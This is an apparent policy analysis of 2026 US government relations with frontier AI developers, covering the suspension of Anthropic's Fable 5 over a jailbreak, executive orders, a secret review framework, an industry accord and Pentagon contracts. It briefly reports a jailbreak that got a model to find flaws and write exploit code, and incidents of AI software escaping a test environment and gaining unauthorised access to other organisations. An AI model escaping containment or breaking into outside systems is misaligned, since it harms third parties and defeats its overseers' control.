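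In March, the Pentagon excluded Claude even though insiders told Axios that it was vastly better for warfare than any other model and that rivals might need months to come close (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Mythos, however, mattered to officials who had taken no part in the Pentagon's quarrel, such as the Treasury secretary, who had to consider the risk to banks. Refusing to use Mythos, as the Pentagon had done with Claude, would not have made it less dangerous in the hands of a hacker.

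By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain risk designation and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic staff met Bessent that spring to discuss the model and possible presidential action on AI. *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security ‘risk’* (Sunil, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that these talks helped Trump's team develop the executive order of 2 June. The White House also invited Amodei to the signing it had planned for 21 May but then cancelled.

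Meanwhile, the Pentagon was reducing its dependence on Anthropic. In May it announced agreements to use AI tools from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and a smaller company, Reflection, on its classified networks (Valinsky, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). In early June, Pete Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation.

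### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including one that diverted questions about hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent on Thursday 11 June. The next day, Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei on Trump's instructions to say that a letter imposing export controls was on its way, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

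The licence requirement applied to foreigners "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so US citizens and permanent residents in the United States could legally have kept their access. But Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Amodei realised that he would have to take the models offline and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick told him that taking them offline was the goal.

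The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's analysis identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

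Neither power fits the order well. The regulation concerns specific countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, including those employed by Anthropic. Letting someone use Fable also probably doesn't count as an export. When a foreigner is in the United States, the rules require a "release" of technology or source code for there to be an export, and a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer.

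Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer its source code. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so a court may never properly test his theory.

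BIS can also send an "is informed" letter without the review that other departments give to licence applications. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

US officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, so the government may well have had relevant test results already. Still, Jassy's call the day before very likely affected the timing. His access appears to have badly hurt another company, though Amazon had little reason to sabotage a business it partly owned.

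### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an interest in saying so, but outside cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

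Officials were angry about Anthropic's conduct as well as the flaw. "They screwed us," one told Axios (*"They screwed us"*, 2026). Officials complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, released the model anyway and at first dismissed Amazon's report. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release and that it had never refused to fix the problem.

Trust was already low. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing to be threatened.

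Anthropic probably had the better technical argument, given the experts' letter. But if officials expected more serious jailbreaks, they had some reason to worry more about Fable than about GPT-5.5, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from Mythos's abilities.

### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. Two government bodies, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, a drawback for a product that many people use to write software.

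In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also made four commitments to the government:

1. to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, where these matter for national security
2. to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and warn the government about them
3. to supply staff and computing power for joint research
4. to help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers

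These commitments required money and staff time from Anthropic but little compromise of its principles. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Even when protesting the order on the night it was issued, Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. None of the commitments concerned mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

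Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, roughly 100 according to Quartz (2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that all of the approved organisations were American, so cyber defenders in allied countries still had to wait. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

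He had addressed his first letter to Amodei but sent later ones to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. Wingrove and Metz's sources said that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks and that this reduced friction. One of Axios' sources denied that Amodei had stepped aside, and said Brown was useful because he could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Brown's expertise may have mattered more than his manner, but Anthropic kept expanding his role with the White House after the technical problem was over.

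### Did OpenAI get the same treatment?

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of partners, whom the government approved one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

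| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Government action | Binding licence requirement | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Access during the review | None for two weeks, then Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations | Small group of approved partners |
| General release | Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days offline | 9 July, 13 days after the preview began |

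The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. It took away a product that Anthropic's customers were already using, while OpenAI only had to postpone one. It also took no action against GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic said that model could do everything described in Amazon's report.

OpenAI's better relations with the White House might explain the difference, but so might timing, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and had good reason to agree to a request. Neither Sam Altman's access nor Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to Trump's political committee exempted OpenAI from the review. Altman later called the process "very productive", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

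### Who chooses the customers?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners in their early releases. The White House would control these approvals through Gold Eagle, a new programme that the administration had presented as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

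The reports about future releases rest on anonymous sources, and only one report described Gold Eagle's role in approving customers. The evidence for June is much stronger. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his letter of 26 June and reserved the right to change it "at any time". The same day, OpenAI said it had shared its partners' names with the government at the administration's request.

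The official's denial may be legally correct, because the June executive order makes cooperation voluntary. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", which seems fair.

By this stage the two companies appear to have faced much the same system. CNBC's sources described the same approval requirement for both. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August both companies also reviewed with officials the administration's framework for vetting models, which the White House decided to share only with participating companies. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials apply it equally.

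The restrictions also divided Trump's allies in the technology industry. In late June, David Sacks, who was no longer the president's AI adviser, warned that limiting releases departed from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His argument served Anthropic's interests as well as OpenAI's, even though Anthropic had been funding his side's opponents on AI regulation.

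### Lutnick trusts Anthropic and Michael does not

Lutnick told Axios on 2 September that he trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Emil Michael posted the next day that the company was still a designated supply chain risk for the Pentagon and its suppliers (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael was legally correct, because Judge Lin's ruling a week earlier had left one of the two designations in force.

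The two men had wanted different things from Anthropic. Anthropic introduced the tighter limits that Commerce wanted on public use of its models, but still refused the looser limits that the Pentagon wanted on military use. Resolving the dispute with Commerce was therefore no particular reason to expect progress with the Pentagon.

Michael had separated the two in May, when he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the channel that the company was "definitely" still a risk, citing the appeals court. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or the supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

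Freedom Bunker reports that Steve Bannon complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messages better and that this was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". Anthropic had sold its shares at $83. They rose as high as $115.10 on the first day, closed at $97.17 and were trading at around $87.63 early the next morning. They had been falling since the first day's peak, so Michael's remarks probably do not explain the whole drop. The remarks do show that the Pentagon was willing to embarrass a company that two cabinet secretaries had spent months working with.

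Trump could have ended the disagreement. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, he said after a G7 meeting in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The Pentagon still kept its designation of the company. Trump may have been content for the White House to use Mythos while Hegseth kept Claude out of weapons.

### Personal ties and capability

Jensen Huang's access depended heavily on his relationship with Trump, who took his calls and helped him get his job back, but Anthropic's depended on its model. Anthropic could therefore send Brown to Washington in place of Amodei, and Lutnick could negotiate with the company even while his colleagues complained about its chief executive.

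Anthropic got a meeting with Wiles and Bessent because of what its models could do. Their capability also brought it some influence over an executive order and, in June, the attention of enough officials to settle a technical dispute in under three weeks. The Pentagon still did not take the company back. A president may make an exception for a friend, but capability did not protect Anthropic from a sudden order and probably made one more likely. The hacking ability that interested Wiles in April also alarmed Lutnick in June, and it gave officials a reason to control a product they needed.

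Technical capability and personal ties are hard to separate. Trump has said that he decided against breaking up Nvidia because of its lead in technology, and that he got to know Huang only afterwards, so capability came first there too. OpenAI had both a powerful model and good personal ties, but it still had to wait for the government before releasing GPT-5.6 widely.

A company that gains access because of its models' capabilities can also lose it quickly. Axios reported that, by late June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. If officials can get what they need from another American developer, they will have less reason to work with one they find difficult.

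## How do companies with access shape federal AI safety rules?

While Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with officials over individual models, leaders of several AI companies also tried to influence the general rules, which are mainly executive orders, unpublished procedures and voluntary promises.

### State AI laws

Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* notes that Trump scrapped Joe Biden's 2023 AI safety order on his first day back in office. That left AI safety rules to the states, which had considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and passed about 100.

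A bill before Congress in the spring of 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic lobbied members to vote against it. White House staff complained at a meeting about the lobbying and about the former Biden officials Anthropic had hired. Most other technology chief executives were trying to win the administration's favour at the time.

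In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and attached conditions to some federal broadband money, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. Trump's officials also had to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depended largely on the lawsuits and on how much states wanted the money.

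Shortly before Trump acted on state AI rules, Jensen Huang told a small group in the Oval Office that the president needed to prevent a patchwork of them, according to *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in *Hindustan Times*. The group included David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Huang may have affected the timing, but the policy did not start with him. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same thing, and a White House adviser had already proposed it several times.

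### A night of phone calls

The order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026 is better evidence that access can change a rule, because a draft leaked and can be compared with the signed version. The draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, invited developers to give the government a model up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

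Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes one call that morning from Sacks, who had left his post in March. An official said Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody". Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) cites Semafor's reporting that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies down and help China. OpenAI had supported the original draft.

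Trump signed the new version twelve days later, with the window cut to 30 days, though industry officials had wanted 14. Tech Times, citing an Axios source, also credits Sacks with making the process voluntary and ruling out mandatory licensing. However, the leaked May draft already contained both terms, in nearly the same words as the final order quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Sacks may have secured those terms earlier, but the May calls can't have produced them.

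The shorter, 30-day window may not have mattered much in practice. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available 13 days after its restricted preview began, well within either limit. A 90-day window would also have strained the government's testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, if every developer used the full 90 days, officials would be reviewing about six models at once, compared with two under the 30-day limit.

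But in this episode Trump changed course within hours, against his own officials' plans, after people with access called him. The callers seem to have changed what he signed, though they were probably reminding him of a view he already held. One source told reporters that he "just hates regulation".

Companies with access to the White House did not end government interference with model releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that, without a settled process, officials would act case by case through back channels. Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was an example.

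### The August talks

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review process. On 4 August, three days after the deadline, they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finish it, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Disclosures in July had made the need for some kind of review more obvious. OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and later said the software had targeted three more companies. Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations.

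*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that companies were also pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". A supplier that discusses both safety and contracts with the government has a good reason to accept an officially optional test, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Officials may also be reluctant to disrupt a supplier they depend on.

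The framework covers closed models, which developers keep under their own control, but exempts open models, which anyone can download. Meta and Nvidia took part in talks on a review that will not apply to the open models they are developing. The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have copies. A pre-release check is arguably more useful for an open model than for a closed one, which the developer can switch off.

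Competition with China could explain the exemption without any special influence from Meta or Nvidia. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot release open models, and Trump had said the week before that he did not want restrictions to put the United States in second place. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. These included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all had access.

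The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the real purpose is to give the government early warning of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That might justify classifying the test questions and results, but it's a weaker reason to hide the procedure.

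Secrecy could also hurt newcomers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the large companies have seen the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Given the exemption, small developers of closed models probably have the most to lose, because they can't easily plan a release around rules they haven't read. Officials could use an opaque process against a company they dislike, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

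### A regulator or a ratings board

Meanwhile, officials were considering a permanent body to test models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in a July essay and briefed the White House over the summer. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. The idea was gaining momentum by late July, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

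FINRA is only partly independent of the industry it regulates. The more than 3,000 firms it oversees fund it and have representatives on its board, although it reports to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Next Web's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) explains that FINRA also has little role in approving new investment products. Approving new products is roughly what the AI body would do.

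In mid-August officials presented the plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. Trump then called Zuckerberg. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Another person said he did not ask Trump to change his position, only to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation. If the second account is right, he was trying to influence how the watchdog would behave rather than stop it.

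Sacks wanted an even weaker body, like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary film ratings system. He mocked the regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He was unusually open about why an industry might volunteer for rules, arguing on his podcast that the film industry's standards had prevented more intrusive government action.

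### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six weeks after the call, Zuckerberg had drafted a set of voluntary rules himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Huang, who helped win over the other companies. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

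Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It has four layers, and the companies agreed dates for each when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
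| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates come from Stan and from *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Stan notes that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and still calls the company a risk, is one of the task force's vice chairs.

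The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what it intends. A developer with undemanding controls could therefore pass as long as they worked as designed. The minimum standards due in January could fix this if the companies agree on demanding ones, but the White House describes them as "minimum internal standards", which may leave each company to write its own.

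Even so, the accord is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, applies during training as well as before release, and makes no exception for open models. Zuckerberg had opposed a 90-day review, and perhaps a regulator, but he committed Meta to outside audits. The signatories also agreed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law eventually.

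Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but did not sign the document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Lisa Su of AMD and the executives from Palantir, a data software company, did not sign either. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, so the accord has a significant gap in its coverage without them. It also lacks smaller developers, such as Reflection, which the Pentagon had approved for its classified networks in May.

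### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic was also circulating a bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. This was ordinary lobbying, not White House access, but the bill showed what a safety-focused developer was willing to propose in private.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish safety information and hire outside evaluators. An evaluator that found certain imminent risks would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury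 to more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Critics thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill was too weak to meet that condition. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, lists many of their objections. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would require judges to weigh harm to the developer but not harm to the public. He thought it would leave people less protected than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER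 Act, which was already before the House. In his view, the main differences were that Anthropic's bill gave officials much less power to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency.

Bullock also criticised the bill for not requiring evaluators to have a licence. Developers choose and pay the evaluators, who would therefore compete to be cheap and undemanding. The accord doesn't require licences either, so the same objection applies to the auditors that six companies are due to hire under it by 31 December.

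Sacks attacked the bill from the opposite direction, saying it would class too many systems as frontier models and hurt startups, Constantin reports.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered on 18 October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the damage thresholds came from California law and that Anthropic would reconsider them. He promised measures against "evaluator shopping" and clearer wording on state powers. He also pointed out that the bill would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model and would require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and into outside systems. Both provisions respond directly to the July incidents.

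Self-interest probably explains part of the draft. Lutnick had taken Fable offline in a few hours, over a flaw unlikely to meet a $1 billion threshold. Under Anthropic's bill, only Commerce could suspend a model, and it would have to convince a judge first. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls, the power Lutnick had used, so it might not have prevented a repeat. But a company can have both selfish and good reasons for the same clause. As Bullock noted, even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly, and in 2026 Anthropic had more reason than most to be wary.

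### Private and public positions

| Company | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported the 90-day draft in May | Sam Altman said the 30-day order "gets the balance right" |
| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed the 90-day draft and reportedly the regulator | Zuckerberg wrote that even a month's delay would "add significant risk to American leadership" |
| Google | Hassabis briefed officials on his regulator | Hassabis proposed the same thing in an essay; Google took no position |
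| Anthropic | Circulated a bill overriding some state laws, with a high bar for blocking models | Asked for strong federal rules before any override; Amodei called for slower development |

Zuckerberg and Hassabis seem to have told officials much what they told the public. OpenAI's private position was stricter than its public one, though it may simply have preferred to praise an order it couldn't change. Anthropic's private position was weaker than its public one. Cimino says this was because the company had not yet worked out how to turn Amodei's ideas about slowing development into law. In August, none of the largest developers had publicly endorsed or opposed the regulator outright, even though officials had shown several of them the plan. Voters and legislators therefore had little idea what the companies were asking for.

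### Capture or expertise?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Companies might use their access to keep rules weak, or to write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. On a more favourable view, officials need the companies' technical knowledge, and safety-focused developers can use their access to raise standards for everyone.

There is good evidence that some company leaders used their access to keep rules weak. The review window shrank after phone calls from people who wanted it shorter. Zuckerberg objected to a regulator, or at least to a strict one, and then drafted an accord under which companies choose their own auditors. The 90-day draft was voluntary before anyone called, so The Next Web overstates the industry's influence when it says that every binding review comes back voluntary after the industry objects. Trump's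 early revocation of Biden's order suggests that he would have chosen fairly weak rules anyway.

The evidence that rules burden newcomers is much weaker. The August framework leaves out open models and, according to Politico, cheaper AI software. The accord binds only the companies that signed it. So far, the companies with access have mostly asked for fewer obligations for themselves rather than more for others. Secrecy is the main exception, and it could become serious if government customers start to expect models that have passed the review.

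Officials do need technical help. Anthropic's warning about Mythos did much to persuade an administration hostile to regulation that it should test models at all, and talks between the company's staff and Scott Bessent helped to shape the June order. This is the best example of a safety-focused developer raising standards for others. But much of the effect came from a public announcement, and the talks were about what the model could do. The callers in May, by contrast, made an argument about competition with China that officials had already heard many times and could assess without an executive's help.

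Access also seems to work better for blocking a rule than for making one. A new rule needs the agreement of several departments and usually takes weeks to draft, whereas a few calls were enough to stop the May signing. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei could all get senior officials to listen, but the regulator Hassabis wanted still did not exist in early December, and OpenAI's support did not save the 90-day window.

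Officials would depend less on companies if the government had strong testers of its own. The Commerce Department has a testing centre, which has agreements with frontier developers to examine models before release. But in November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If those concerns are justified, a chief executive who can call the president may be able to influence the testers as well as the rules.

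## Does access favour less cautious developers?

By 1 May 2026, nine weeks after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies to use their technology on its classified networks. All eight had accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic refused. If the government usually buys AI this way, the practice could favour less cautious developers in three ways. Agencies may choose suppliers with looser terms. Other developers may loosen their terms for fear of being excluded too. The companies that win contracts also gain money, data and influence, which could help them build better models.

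Access would make the problem worse if it helped careless developers win the work, or if only well-connected developers could keep their restrictions without losing work.

### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement on 27 February, hours after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract. The Pentagon may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system. The government had just dropped Anthropic for insisting on limits in the first two areas.

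OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than it sounds, because it forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that its own directive asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't relax the limit by rewriting its policy. The published text cites the directive by date, but it refers to several other rules only as "applicable", which would normally mean whatever is in force when the model is used.

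OpenAI got more on surveillance. On 2 March, after a backlash from staff and customers, it announced a new clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government buys commercially. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say agencies may lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI, so the clause is stricter than the law. But it covers only intentional surveillance, so it might not protect Americans whose data turns up in a search for somebody else.

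That is close to what Dario Amodei had wanted, because he worried that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI a limit that it had refused to Anthropic, the contract terms can't fully explain why OpenAI got a deal and Anthropic got a designation. Warren asked Pete Hegseth about this in July. But Anthropic was negotiating until 4 March, and OpenAI says it asked the government to offer every developer the same terms, so Anthropic may have received a similar offer in the last days of the talks.

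OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and the company keeps "full discretion" over the software that blocks forbidden uses. This complicates the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic was a risk partly because it could enforce its restrictions through the model itself, but OpenAI advertises that it can enforce its own limits with software too. The Pentagon would presumably reply that OpenAI has less to enforce because it has agreed to every lawful use.

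Outsiders can't check how much control OpenAI has. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside troops in "warfighting support settings", and the government redacted its entire "System Oversight" section. Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. If that's right, the Pentagon wanted looser terms than it got.

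### Google's contract and the May agreements

Google agreed to classified use in late April, on terms that lawyers consider more permissive. The table compares the known wording with the position over which Anthropic's talks failed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, even with bought data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
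| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | None where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety settings | Anthropic trains the model; the Pentagon tests each version | OpenAI decides | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Experts told Nolan that the phrase "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which relies on reporting by The Information. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that Google must help remove any safeguard in its models that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. On the comparison with OpenAI, he cautioned that the company has published only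 a small part of its contract and that other parts may undermine its assurances.

xAI's terms are mostly unknown. Warren's letter cites an Axios report of 23 February that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models in classified systems. That was a day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so the exclusion can't have frightened xAI into signing.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Reflection. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it added Oracle a few hours later. The announcement, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, refers to "lawful operational use" but gives no contract language. The terms may differ between companies. One company said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft,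 AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

Of the eight companies that signed, Nvidia and Oracle mainly supply chips and computing power, and Amazon and Microsoft host other companies' models as well as their own. The signatures therefore don't mean that eight frontier developers gave up restrictions.

The contract papers don't yet allow a full comparison either. The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI and Google documents it had received, but it was still waiting for the government to release those companies' classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

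### Civilian agencies kept buying Claude

Civilian agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government. In 2025 it made deals with all four frontier developers at almost no cost to agencies. The table combines GSA's announcements with the price list in its *Buy SI*, last updated on 25 November 2026.

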